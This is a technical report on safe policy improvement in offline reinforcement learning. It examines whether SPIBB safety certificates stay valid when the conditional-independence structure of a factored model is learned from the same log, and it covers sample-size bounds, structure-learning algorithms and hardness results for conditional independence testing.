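# Can safety certificates rest on structural assumptions learned from data?

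## What a safety certificate promises and how independence enters it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, acts, receives a reward and meets a new situation. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In many applications a policy is already running, for example to control a heating system, conduct telephone dialogues or schedule irrigation. Its operators would like to replace it with a better one computed from its records. Often they cannot test the new policy first, and a bad one can do harm for a long time before anyone notices. A safety certificate is a statement, with a given error probability, that the new policy performs at least as well as the one it replaces or meets some fixed threshold.

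A safety certificate takes a great deal of data to support. It takes far less when some variables in the environment do not depend on others, because an analyst can then pool observations from situations whose differences are irrelevant. But someone has to know which differences are irrelevant, and that knowledge often comes from the same data that supports the certificate.

### Policies, values and logs

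For example, a building might have three rooms in a loop of air ducts, with a fan that blows air from room 1 to room 2, from room 2 to room 3 and from room 3 back to room 1. Each room is either cold or warm. A state specifies which rooms are cold and which are warm, so there are eight states. At every step a controller heats one room or none, which gives four actions and 32 state-action pairs. Each pair has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state, but the controller's owner does not know these probabilities. This model is called a Markov decision process, and its defining property is that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action.

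A policy assigns a probability to every action in each state. The controller's reward, for example, might rise with each warm room and fall with the heat used. The discounted value of a policy is the expected sum of its future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps away has about 36 percent of the weight of an immediate one. The baseline is the policy already in use. The log is a long list of the baseline's transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

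Safe policy improvement is the task of computing, from the log alone, a policy that is with high probability no worse than the baseline up to a stated tolerance. Write V(π) for the value of the new policy and V(π_b) for that of the baseline. The requirement is

P( V(π) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the error probability and ζ the tolerance. The definition has been stable for years, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) still uses the same two parameters.

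The probability is over the random logs that the baseline could produce. If the baseline were run many times and the same method turned each new log into a policy, at most a fraction δ of those policies would fall short by more than ζ. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, describe their bounds as Bayesian because their criterion derives from one that averages over plausible environments. But the sampling inequality behind the bounds treats the environment as fixed and the log as random, and we can ask whether a stated error rate is true only under that interpretation.

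The requirement is also weaker than the word "safe" suggests. A positive ζ allows the new policy to be somewhat worse than the old one. A method that always returns the baseline meets the requirement, so the interesting question is how much data a method needs before it departs from the baseline. The definition also doesn't cover dangerous events as such. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat safe policy improvement as a guarantee about performance. To give a guarantee about unsafe states, they add a separate shield that restricts the policy to actions that are provably safe under a given model.

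### Baseline bootstrapping

The obvious way to use a log is to estimate the transition probabilities from observed frequencies and compute the best policy for the estimated model, but this goes wrong where the log has little data. If the baseline tried an action only twice and had good luck both times, the action looks excellent in the estimated model, and an optimiser will favour it. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) note in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* that even on very small tasks the rarest state-action pair almost always has a count of zero.

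Laroche and colleagues dealt with this by letting the new policy depart from the baseline only where the log is thick. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping or SPIBB, begins by counting how often each state-action pair occurs in the log and which states followed it. It marks every pair with fewer than m visits. For a marked pair, the new policy must give the action exactly the probability that the baseline gave it. Everywhere else the algorithm is free to optimise in the estimated model. ("Bootstrapping" here means leaning on the baseline and has nothing to do with statistical resampling.)

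Suppose that when all three rooms are cold, the baseline heats room 1 with probability 0.5, room 2 with probability 0.3 and room 3 with probability 0.15, and does nothing with probability 0.05. The log holds 5,000, 3,000, 1,500 and 500 examples of these actions, in that order. With a threshold of m = 1,000, only doing nothing has too few examples, so the new policy keeps its probability at 0.05. The remaining 0.95 goes to the heating action with the highest estimated value. The algorithm does this in every state, recomputes the values under the revised policy and repeats until the policy stops changing.

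How large must m be? The proof needs the estimated distribution over next states to lie within some distance ε of the true one at every unmarked pair. The distance is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. An inequality due to Tsachy Weissman and colleagues supplies the link to sample size: for a distribution over k outcomes and n independent samples, the chance of an L1 error of ε or more is at most (2^k − 2) · exp(−nε²/2). In a model without structure any state might follow any other, so k is the number of states S. The bound must hold for all S · A pairs at once, where A is the number of actions, and each pair therefore gets an equal share of δ. Solving for n gives the threshold

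m = (2/ε²) · ln( S · A · 2^S / δ ).

Researchers call this version flat, because it treats each state as an indivisible item with no inner parts. The certificate that comes out has the tolerance

ζ = 4εV_max/(1 − γ) − (estimated gain),

where V_max is a bound on the size of any return and the estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model. If the estimated gain exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the certificate covers a real improvement.

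### Conditional independence and factored models

Flat counting ignores the fact, obvious to anyone who has seen the building, that air reaches room 2 only from room 1. Whether room 2 will be warm at the next step depends on the heater and the current temperatures of rooms 1 and 2. Once these are known, the temperature of room 3 adds nothing. This is an example of conditional independence. X and Y are independent given Z if, once Z is known, X carries no further information about Y. If the heater's state and the temperatures of rooms 1 and 2 are unknown, room 3 does help to predict room 2, because air flows from one to the other and they tend to be warm on the same days.

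A state variable's parents are the variables its next value depends on, and its in-degree is the number of parents it has. Here room 2's parents are room 1 and room 2 itself, and every room has an in-degree of two. A factored model describes the environment variable by variable. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that each variable's next value depends only on its parents and the action. The second is that, given the current state and action, the variables' next values are independent of one another, so the probability of a whole next state is the product of the probabilities of the individual next values. The second assumption can fail even when every parent set is right. For example, if someone opens the front door and chills all three rooms in the same step, and the log has no entry for the door, the product gives the wrong probability.

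One can draw a factored model as a diagram with the current variables on the left, the next ones on the right and an arrow from each parent to its child. Read statistically, an arrow means that the parent helps to predict the child. Read causally, it means that forcing the parent to a different value would change the child, and a diagram read this way is a causal graph. The two readings can differ when there is a confounder, an unrecorded influence on both action and outcome. For example, a caretaker whose involvement is not logged might both override the heating and open windows on mild days, creating a link between heater and temperature that the heater did not cause. A certificate concerns what will happen after the actions change, so it needs the causal reading at least for the arrows that leave the action. SPIBB justifies this reading by assuming that the baseline chose each action based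 only on the recorded state.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) extends SPIBB to factored models. Its example is three rooms in a row, where the first shares a wall only with the second. The middle room of such a row depends on all three, which leaves nothing to pool for it. The one-way loop avoids this. For each variable and action, the algorithm counts how often each configuration of the variable's parents occurred, rather than counting visits to whole states. In the loop, to predict room 2 when rooms 1 and 2 are cold, it uses every such moment in the log, whatever the state of room 3. It can optimise a state-action pair only if the relevant parent configuration has enough visits for every variable.

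Factored SPIBB can also allow actions that the baseline never took in a given state. Suppose that the baseline never heated room 1 while rooms 1 and 2 were cold and room 3 was warm. Flat SPIBB must copy the baseline there, so it can never choose that action. Factored SPIBB can predict the result by combining data from other states. It learns what happens to room 1 from moments when room 1 was cold and room 3 warm, to room 2 from moments when rooms 1 and 2 were cold, and to room 3 from moments when room 2 was cold and room 3 warm. If all three counts are high enough, the new policy may heat room 1 in that state, even though the log contains no example of it. The evidence for the action then depends entirely on the assumed structure, with no direct observation to check it against.

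The threshold changes too. Errors in the separate predictions add up, so with N variables each prediction has to be accurate to ε/N instead of ε, and this puts a factor N² in front. In exchange, the exponent shrinks from the number of states to the number of values D that a single variable can take. With Q for the number of combinations of variable, action and parent configuration, the factored threshold is

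m_i = (2N²/ε²) · ln( Q · 2^D / δ ).

### What the saving amounts to

Simão and Spaan give both thresholds in *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*. We can compare them for a larger building, with ten rooms in the same kind of loop and four actions, such as four settings of a central heater. This building has ten binary variables with two parents each. We set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05.

Without structure there are 2^10 = 1,024 states and 4,096 state-action pairs. The logarithm is 721.1, of which 709.8 comes from the 2^S term. Multiplying the logarithm by 2/ε² = 200 gives a threshold of about 144,219 visits per pair. If the visits are spread evenly, the data log must contain 144,219 × 4,096 transitions, or about 590.7 million, before every pair is free.

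With structure, each variable has four parent configurations under each of four actions, so Q = 10 × 4 × 4 = 160. The logarithm is ln(160 × 4 / 0.05) = 9.457 and the factor in front is 20,000, so the threshold is about 189,144, which is higher than the flat threshold. Structure still reduces the total data needed because each transition adds to one configuration's count for all ten variables at once, and each variable has only 16 combinations of configuration and action to fill. If the transitions are spread evenly, 189,144 × 16, or about 3.03 million, are enough. The flat model needs 195 times as many.

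Part of that ratio comes from a loose flat bound. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) treat a jump to one of many next states as a chain of two-way choices. They use the chain only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change, but the exponent S disappears from the threshold. Written in terms of ε, the threshold becomes (2/ε²) · ln(8S²A²/δ), which is about 4,342 visits per pair in the ten-room building. The same approach does little for the factored version, whose variables already have only two outcomes.

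| | Flat SPIBB | Flat, bound of Wienhöft and colleagues | Factored SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations to fill | 4,096 | 4,096 | 160 |
| Visits needed for each | 144,219 | 4,342 | 189,144 |
| Combinations that one transition adds to | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Transitions if evenly spread | 590.7 million | 17.8 million | 3.03 million |

Compared with the tighter flat bound, independence reduces the number of transitions required by a factor of about six at ten variables. The advantage grows quickly with size because each additional binary variable doubles the number of states. At twenty variables with two parents each, the same formulas give about 29.8 billion transitions for the tighter flat bound and 13 million for the factored one. For large systems, whether a certificate is possible at all depends on structure, so people are tempted to assume it even when they are unsure it holds.

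All these figures assume that visits are spread evenly. A real baseline visits some states constantly and others almost never, so its log would have to be longer. However, SPIBB does not need every state-action pair to pass the threshold. With a shorter log, it copies the baseline more often and its guarantee remains valid.

A more serious reservation is that ε measures the model's error, not the loss in value. Take returns between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. The first term of ζ is then 4 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 8, but no two policies can differ in value by more than 2, so the certificate guarantees nothing. To bring that term down to 0.1, ε would have to be 0.00125, and every total in the table would grow by a factor of 6,400, to about 3.8 trillion transitions for flat SPIBB and 19 billion for the factored version. With 100 states, the same discount factor and a tolerance of 0.1, the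 improved bounds of Wienhöft and colleagues still require more than 10 million samples per state-action pair, which they call infeasible in practice.

Experimenters therefore set the thresholds by hand. Simão and Spaan searched for the smallest values that kept their algorithms safe in simulation. In the Taxi problem, a standard 500-state test in which a simulated taxi carries passengers, these were 10 visits for flat SPIBB and 20 for the factored version. The flat formula would require about 71,500 visits at the ε and δ used above. With 50 logged episodes, the baseline scored −25.9 on average, flat SPIBB −24.4 and factored SPIBB −5.9, and 99 percent of the factored runs scored about −9.7 or better. In a second problem, the upkeep of a ring of eight computers, the baseline always took the same action in a given state, and only the factored algorithms could improve on it. The gains were large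 and came without visible harm, but the theorem's error probability no longer applies at such low thresholds. Simão and Spaan also gave the algorithm the correct parents.

### Where the structure comes from

The threshold formula takes the parents as an input, however the user found them, but how far the certificate can be trusted depends heavily on where they came from. Some structure is known by design. Whoever laid the ducts knows which rooms they connect, and whoever wrote a simulator can see which variables enter which update. They can still make errors, but the user can look for those in the drawings or the code without consulting the log.

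Other structural assumptions come from experts. An engineer may judge that the wall between two rooms insulates well enough to ignore the heat passing through it. That judgement may be wrong, and δ does not include the chance of that, but it does not depend on chance patterns in this particular log. Simão (2023) remarks in his dissertation, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that experts struggle to specify every dependency correctly once a problem has many variables, and these are the problems where structure helps most.

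When neither drawings nor experts can settle the structure, it has to be learned from data. An algorithm infers each variable's parents from the log and passes them to factored SPIBB or another certification method, which need not use a model of the environment. The same log is then used both to decide which observations count as interchangeable and to supply those observations.

The guarantee for factored SPIBB is conditional in all three cases. In Simão's version the theorem holds "given the dependency function" of the underlying environment, that is, given the true parents. Its δ covers only unlucky counts. Suppose that, in the three-room example, the wall between rooms 2 and 3 leaks heat, so that room 3 is a parent of room 2, but the model omits it. When rooms 1 and 2 are cold and the heater in room 2 is on, let room 2 become warm with probability 0.9 if room 3 is warm and 0.5 if room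 3 is cold. If room 3 was warm in 80 percent of these moments in the log, the pooled frequency converges to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. For the states in which room 3 is cold, the L1 error is then 0.64, while the proof allows 0.1/3, or about 0.033. More data only brings the estimate closer to 0.82. Once the counts pass the threshold, the algorithm still marks the pair as known and issues the certificate with the same δ.

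A guarantee can still hold, however, when one of its ingredients is estimated from the log. Simão and colleagues studied the case where the baseline policy is unknown, as with human decision-makers, and has to be estimated from the frequencies of its actions. They showed that the error probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, where δ′ is a further allowance for error in the estimated baseline, and that the tolerance grows by a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of logged episodes. Their proof addresses the double use of the log by arguing that a policy fitted to a log lies closer to that log than to a fresh one of the same size. But the error in an estimated baseline shrinks smoothly as data accumulate, whereas a parent set is either right or wrong, and if it stays wrong, the counts collected under it converge to the wrong number. Does the stated error probability still hold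 when a certificate rests on a learned structure that is wrong?

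## The view that structure can be learned inside the guarantee

Simão and Spaan argue in *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (2019) that the error probability can still hold when the structure is wrong, because a certificate needs accurate predictions and a wrong parent set can still give them. Their algorithm learns the parents from the log. It uses its predictions only where rival parent sets agree and the log has enough data to compare them, and it copies the baseline everywhere else. The δ in their theorem covers a bad choice of parents as well as sampling error in the counts. Users no longer have to supply the diagram, but they must still make two assumptions about it.

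### Learners that can answer "I do not know"

The algorithm depends on a kind of learner that Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) defined in *Knows What It Knows*. For each input, the learner returns either a prediction or "I do not know". The user fixes a class of hypotheses, an accuracy ε and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the run must lie within ε of the truth. The number of "I do not know" answers must also stay below a fixed bound, which rules out a learner that never predicts.

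The inputs may arrive in any order, even one an adversary picks. This suits policy updates, because the new policy will visit states in different proportions from the baseline, and a guarantee about average accuracy over the log would not apply to the new proportions.

The simplest noisy example is a coin with an unknown bias. The learner answers "I do not know" for the first (1/2ε²) · ln(2/δ) tosses, which is 185 at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and then returns the observed share of heads. A learner with several hypotheses can often predict before it has found the right one. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other regular is there to stop him. The owner doesn't know who either of them is, but can safely predict a quiet evening if every pair of suspects not yet ruled out implies one.

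Researchers first used these learners in agents that explore. Such an agent treats an unknown state-action pair as highly rewarding, which leads it to try that pair. Simão and Spaan consider this optimism unsuitable where safety matters. In their method, the new policy instead copies the baseline when a learner outputs "I do not know".

### Comparing parent sets in pairs

Simão and Spaan tried two learners of this kind. One is a test from *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* by Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007). The user caps the in-degree, and the learner considers every parent set of that size. In the ten-room loop with a cap of two, room 2 has 45 candidate pairs of parents. For every two of these pairs, the learner takes the three or four rooms they contain and counts how often room 2 became warm under each configuration of those rooms.

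In a given state, a candidate must pass two checks. Each combination of the candidate with a rival must have at least m observations that match the state, and the estimates from all these combinations must lie within ε₁ of one another. If no candidate passes, the learner outputs "I do not know".

If the candidate is not the true pair, rooms 1 and 2, then one of its 44 rivals is. The estimate that includes the true parents is accurate once it has enough data, because adding irrelevant rooms to the right ones does no harm. Any candidate that passes has to agree with that estimate, so even if it is the wrong parent set, its prediction in this state is nearly right.

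For example, suppose rooms 1 and 7 almost always have the same temperature in the log. When both are warm, the learner may pick rooms 2 and 7 as the parents of room 2. Its prediction is still correct, because in the log a warm room 7 means a warm room 1. When rooms 1 and 7 differ, the combination of rooms 1, 2 and 7 has too few observations, so the learner makes no prediction and the policy copies the baseline. The test also detects the heat leak from room 3 that made the fixed diagram fail, if the cap is at least three. When room 3 is cold, a candidate that omits it gives an estimate of 0.82 in some combinations and 0.5 in those that include room 3. The L1 distance between these estimates is 0.64, so the candidate fails.

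The same argument justifies using the log twice. With high probability, all the estimates that include the true parents are accurate at the same time, so it makes no difference which candidate the data favoured.

This protection takes a lot of data. Combinations of four binary variables have 16 configurations to fill instead of 4. The estimates also have to be more precise. Two estimates that are each accurate to within e can differ by 2e, so ε₁ must be at least 2e or the test might reject the true parents. A wrong candidate that passes can then be off by as much as 3e. Keeping the total error the same therefore requires each estimate to be three times as precise, which takes nine times as many observations. Together the two effects multiply the data needed by about 36, before a further logarithmic increase for the number of comparisons. For ten variables this gives about 109 million evenly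 spread transitions, compared with 17.8 million for the tighter flat bound. For twenty variables it gives about 470 million, compared with 29.8 billion for the flat bound. In theory, then, learning the structure this way reduces the data needed only in larger systems.

### Comparing forecasting records

The other learner comes from *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009). In the paper's analogy, a newcomer to a town with k weather forecasters wants to find out which one to trust. Each forecaster stands for a candidate parent set, and each forecast is the probability that room 2 will be warm, estimated from the variables in that set alone.

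The learner scores each forecast h against the outcome z, which is 1 or 0, by the squared error (h − z)². If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (h − p)²,

which is lowest when h = p. With a true probability of 0.5, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25 and a forecast of 0.82 one of about 0.35. The learner scores two candidates against each other only when their forecasts clearly differ. After a fixed number of such mismatches, it discards the one with the larger total error. It makes a prediction when all the surviving candidates agree to within ε. With high probability the true parent set is among the survivors, so agreement between them implies agreement with the truth, even though the learner can't tell which of them is the true one.

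This method makes fewer comparisons, so the data it needs to choose between k candidates grow in proportion to k, rather than k² as in the pairwise test. For the 45 candidates in the ten-room loop, that is 45 against 2,025, ignoring factors that the two methods share. Diuk and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on k by more than a constant factor. The constants are large, however. Each forecaster must be accurate to within an eighth of the permitted error, which multiplies the observations it needs by 64.

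### The theorem

Structure-learning SPIBB runs a separate learner for each combination of variable and action, which makes 40 learners in the ten-room building with four actions. Each works to an accuracy of ε/10 and an error probability of δ/40, or 0.01 and 0.00125 with the values used earlier. The algorithm gives each learner the logged transitions that involve its action. For each state-action pair, if any of the ten relevant learners outputs "I do not know", the new policy must copy the baseline there. Otherwise the algorithm multiplies the ten predictions to get the probability of each next state.

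The errors of the ten predictions add up to at most ε, and the probability that any of the 40 learners fails is at most 40 × 0.00125 = 0.05. The original SPIBB proof requires only these two bounds. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most ζ, which is 4εV_max/(1 − γ) minus the estimated gain. This is the same tolerance as in flat SPIBB, and its first term is just as impractically large. Instead of assuming that the true parents are given, as the theorem for factored SPIBB does, this theorem assumes that the learners satisfy the definition of Li and colleagues.

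### The experiments

Simão and Spaan tested the algorithm on three simulated problems: Taxi, SysAdmin and Stock-Trading. In SysAdmin, an agent can reboot machines in a ring of nine computers, each of which is more likely to crash when its neighbours are down. In Stock-Trading, an agent trades in three sectors with two stocks each. For each log size, Simão and Spaan generated 50 logs, computed a new policy from each log and measured each policy's value over 1,000 simulated trials.

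In Stock-Trading, factored SPIBB needed about 50 trajectories to find the optimal policy when given the true parents of each variable, and about 200 when the parents were learned by the k-meteorologists method. Flat SPIBB needed about 10,000. At 40 steps per trajectory, these are roughly 2,000, 8,000 and 400,000 transitions. Learning the structure therefore took about four times as much data as being given it, but only about one-fiftieth as much as flat SPIBB. Results in SysAdmin were similar. In Taxi, the structure-learning versions were slightly more conservative than flat SPIBB. Taxi has only four variables, and a diagram of parents describes their independence poorly.

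The learned structures were often wrong. In SysAdmin and Stock-Trading, both learners picked candidates with many missing parents when the log was small. The k-meteorologists method then improved suddenly, once enough mismatches had built up for it to discard candidates. The pairwise test improved, got worse and improved again. Simão and Spaan trace this to a change they had made to the test, which makes it skip configurations that never occur in the log. Without the change, the test could not learn the structure of Taxi at all. But a wrong candidate is harmless only because the learner compares it with the true parents, and the test may skip the configurations that would have shown the candidate to be wrong.

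Missing parents would not matter if the thresholds came from the theorem, but these experiments also used hand-set ones:

| | Taxi | SysAdmin | Stock-Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SPIBB, visits m | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Factored SPIBB with true parents, m | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Pairwise test, m | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Pairwise test, permitted disagreement ε₁ | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| k-meteorologists, m | 10 | 10 | 20 |
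| k-meteorologists, mismatches before discarding | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300 |

We can work out how many visits the theory requires for SysAdmin. Each of the nine machines has three parents (itself and its two neighbours), and there are ten actions: reboot one of the machines or do nothing. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for known parents requires about 177,600 visits to each configuration, whereas Simão and Spaan used 10. A learner that also has to find the parents needs more than the formula requires.

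The share of heads in ten flips of a fair coin has a standard deviation of 0.16, so chance alone can make two estimates agree or disagree at this threshold. Permitting a disagreement of 0.20 would also miss part of the heat leak, because when room 3 is warm, the estimates with and without it are 0.9 and 0.82, an L1 distance of only 0.16. In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still presented a user-specified threshold as the practical alternative to the theoretical one.

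The experiments therefore have to serve as evidence of safety in their own right, and 50 runs are few for that. Suppose that none of the 50 policies for some setting was worse than the baseline. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)^50, which stays above 5 percent until p reaches 5.8 percent. So a perfect record is compatible with a failure rate above the 5 percent that δ = 0.05 allows. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take 299 runs without a failure. The experiments also relied on a simulator to try out the new policies and determine whether a threshold was safe. An operator who has only a log cannot tune a threshold that way.

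### What the learner has to assume

Li and colleagues' definition requires the truth to belong to the class of hypotheses that the user fixed at the start. If it does not, the number of "I do not know" answers is still bounded, but the predictions "need not be accurate". For structure-learning SPIBB, this class contains every model in which no variable has more parents than the cap allows and the variables' next values are independent of one another given the current state and action. The algorithm does not learn either of these conditions from the log.

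An example invented for this report shows what can happen when the cap is too low. Suppose the user sets the cap to two, but some variable's next value is the parity of five others. It is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the five are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the baseline ignores them when choosing actions. The pairwise test uses at most four variables at a time, so it always leaves out at least one of the five. Because the omitted variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the next value is 1 exactly half the time, whatever the values of the variables tested. All the estimates converge to 0.5 and all the candidates agree. The learner certifies the variable as a fair coin, although the current state determines it completely. The L1 error is 1, and more data only makes the agreement closer. The k-meteorologists method fails in the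 same way.

Such an error can lead to a false certificate. Suppose a machine has five valves, which open and close at random, and it jams if someone starts it while an odd number are open. The baseline policy is that of an experienced operator, who starts the machine only when the number is even, so every start in the log succeeds. These starts include every setting of any four valves, because the fifth can always make the number even. With enough data, the learner therefore predicts success in all 32 states, including the 16 in which the operator never started the machine. The reward is 1 for a successful start, −3 for a jam and 0 for waiting. The baseline averages 0.5 per step. The new policy averages 1 under the estimated model, but its true average is −1. Flat SPIBB would have copied the operator in the 16 states with an odd number of open valves, because the log contains no starts there.

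Parity is an extreme case because the dependence cannot be detected in any smaller group of variables. Most dependencies can be, and then the two learners differ. Suppose that the next value is 1 when all five variables are 1 and 0 otherwise, and that these five are the only possible parents. In the state where all five are 1, the pairwise test gets an estimate of 0.25 from three variables and 0.5 from four. Because these estimates differ, it returns "I do not know". The k-meteorologists method uses two variables at a time, and every pair gives the same estimate of 1/8. Because the candidates agree, it predicts 1/8, although the next value is certain to be 1. So the method that did better in SysAdmin and Stock-Trading has less protection against a cap that is too low.

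Neither learner checks the other condition, that the next values are independent of one another, because each learner deals with a single variable. Suppose two machines share a power supply that fails in one step out of ten. Each machine's learner predicts a failure probability of 0.1. Multiplying the two predictions gives a probability of 0.01 that both machines fail together, but the true probability is 0.1. The L1 error in the joint prediction is 0.36, even though each learner is exactly right about its own variable.

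### Doing without the cap

Diuk and colleagues left open how to learn the structure efficiently under weaker assumptions than a known cap. *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2011) presented a method that does not need a known cap. Its algorithm, LSE-RMax, compares models of increasing size, from no parents up to all the variables, and picks the smallest one that no larger model improves on by more than sampling noise would explain. In the parity example, the algorithm would choose the five-parent model, given enough data on every configuration of the five variables.

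Chakraborty and Stone replace the cap with two other assumptions. The environment must be ergodic, so that under any policy every state is reachable from every other. The user must also know a planning horizon for which any plan of that length based on a model with a missing parent earns clearly less than the optimum in the real environment, so that missing parents always show up as lost reward. They argue that the horizon is easier to guess than a cap, because the data required grow exponentially with the cap but only polynomially with the horizon. They still assume that next values are independent of one another.

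The method also needs to explore. Its theoretical version sets aside periods in which the agent seeks out configurations it has rarely seen. In the experiments these periods were unnecessary, and the agent found the correct parents in a ring of eight computers in about 400 steps, with a threshold again tuned by hand. When a larger model has too little data for a comparison, the algorithm treats the smaller one as having passed. This does no lasting harm if the agent can collect the missing data, but a certificate has to work with the existing log. In the valve example the log contains no start with an odd number of valves open, so all the models predict that the machine never jams, and the algorithm chooses the one with no parents. An exploring agent would find the error by jamming the machine, which is what the certificate is supposed to prevent. A later extension, *Sample Efficient Feature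 Selection for Factored MDPs* (2017), also does without the cap, and it too learns while the agent is acting.

### More recent work

Most later work on safe policy improvement with structure again requires the user to supply that structure. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, the user labels the transitions that share an unknown probability, such as the chance of slipping on any square of an icy grid, and the algorithm pools their counts. This reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. The paper leaves learning the structure to future work.

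Its experiments used 1,024 runs per environment, enough to show rare failures. In three of the five environments, some of the new policies performed worse than the baseline. The drops were larger with pooling than with standard SPIBB, even though the labels were correct in every run, because pooling let one unlucky estimate affect many state-action pairs at once. Raising the threshold from 200 visits to 1,000 suppressed the effect in the environment where it was tested, and all the losses stayed within the theorem's wide tolerance. Pooling on a wrong structure would spread errors in the same way, and a higher threshold would not remove them.

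Users still have to supply the factorisation as prior knowledge when the method is applied to larger systems. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) extends factored SPIBB to teams of agents, with up to about 10^41 states. In a ring of eight computers, each with its own agent, the method raised the average return from about 12 to about 22. The paper's theorem has the same ζ as Simão and Spaan's, but adds assumptions about the search procedure. Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli (2025) describe the method again in an overview of ways to scale up SPIBB.

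An exception is *Deep SPI* (2025), which learns a compressed representation of the state together with a model of the environment. It measures how badly the learned model predicts the baseline's own data and includes this loss in the tolerance ζ, so a poor representation weakens the certificate. It does not search for parents or set a cap on them. However, it limits how far the new policy can move by requiring the ratio of the new policy's probability of an action to the baseline's to stay below 1/γ. At γ = 0.95 the limit is about 1.053, so an action that the baseline takes half the time can rise to at most about 53 percent in one update. An action that the baseline never takes stays at zero, so the method loses one of the main advantages of factored SPIBB.

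## The view that independence cannot be certified from samples

Structure-learning SPIBB relies on the user's cap on the number of parents. A statistical test could replace this cap only if it could show which arrows can be removed. Removing the arrow from room 3 to room 2, for instance, would require showing that room 3 adds nothing to the prediction when the other variables are known. If those variables include a continuous quantity, such as an exact temperature, no test can show this without further assumptions, however long the log is.

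### Which error a certificate has to limit

A test of conditional independence starts from the null hypothesis that X and Y are independent given Z, and rejects it only on strong evidence. In the building, X could be the current temperature of room 3, Y the next temperature of room 2, and Z the action and the temperatures of the other rooms. The level of the test is the largest allowed probability of rejecting when X and Y are independent given Z. Its power against a particular dependence is the probability of rejecting when that dependence exists.

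A level of 5 percent therefore limits false claims of dependence, which do little harm to a safety certificate. An unnecessary parent only means that the algorithm needs a longer log, but a missing parent, as with the heat leak, can make its predictions converge to the wrong numbers. The certificate needs a limit on false claims of independence, which the level does not provide. For example, a test that ignores the data and rejects independence at random 5 percent of the time has a level of exactly 5 percent, but it misses any real dependence 95 percent of the time.

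Ordinary tests do better than this, but how much better depends on the log. Suppose that heat from room 3 raises the probability that room 2 becomes warm from 0.85 to 0.9, and that the log holds 100 relevant moments with room 3 warm and 100 with it cold. A standard test comparing the two frequencies at the 5 percent level would detect the difference in about 19 percent of such logs. An analyst who drops the arrow whenever the test fails to reject would drop it in the other 81 percent. The pooled prediction would then be about 0.875, with an L1 error of 0.05, more than the 0.033 allowed in the three-room example. With 1,000 moments of each kind, the test would detect the difference about 92 percent of the time. More data helps here because each room is either cold or warm, so the same configurations recur.

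### A valid test has no power

An exact temperature never comes back. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved what follows from this. Take any sample size n and any level α, and consider all distributions of X, Y and Z that have a density, which means that no single value has a positive probability. Suppose a test satisfies

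P(reject) ≤ α for every such distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z.

Then it also satisfies

P(reject) ≤ α for every such distribution in which they are dependent.

The test is no better than one that ignores the data. This result holds even if all the variables are bounded and the test may use random numbers. X and Y can also be discrete, since the proof requires only Z to be continuous.

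Testing independence is much easier without a conditioning variable. If X and Y are independent, shuffling the X values among the observations does not change the distribution of the data. An analyst can compare the real correlation with the correlations in many shuffled copies and reject independence if the real one is among the largest 5 percent. This permutation test wrongly rejects independence at most 5 percent of the time at every sample size, and it can have high power. To condition on Z, the analyst would have to shuffle only among observations with the same value of Z, but when Z is continuous, no two observations share a value.

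Shah and Peters prove the theorem by hiding X in the last digits of Z. They work in binary, but decimals show the idea. Let Z be 0.73124 and X be 0.58. Appending the digits of X to Z gives 0.7312458, which differs from the original Z by less than 0.00001. The last two digits of the new Z reveal X, so once the new Z is known, X adds nothing to the prediction of Y. Doing this to every observation turns a conditionally dependent distribution into a conditionally independent one while barely changing the data. A little added noise ensures that the new distribution has a density. If the digits are hidden far enough down, the test rejects almost as often as before. A test that rejected the dependent distribution more than α of the time would therefore also reject the independent one more than α of the time, which a test of level α cannot do.

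The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a shorter proof. A large number M of points are drawn from the dependent distribution and treated as a whole population. No two of them share a value of Z, so within this population Z determines both X and Y, which makes X and Y independent given Z. A sample of n observations is then drawn from the population with replacement. Unless some point is drawn twice, the sample is distributed exactly like one from the original distribution, and the probability of a repeat is at most n(n − 1)/2M. The power of the test is therefore at most α + n(n − 1)/2M, where M can be arbitrarily large.

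### The version a certificate needs

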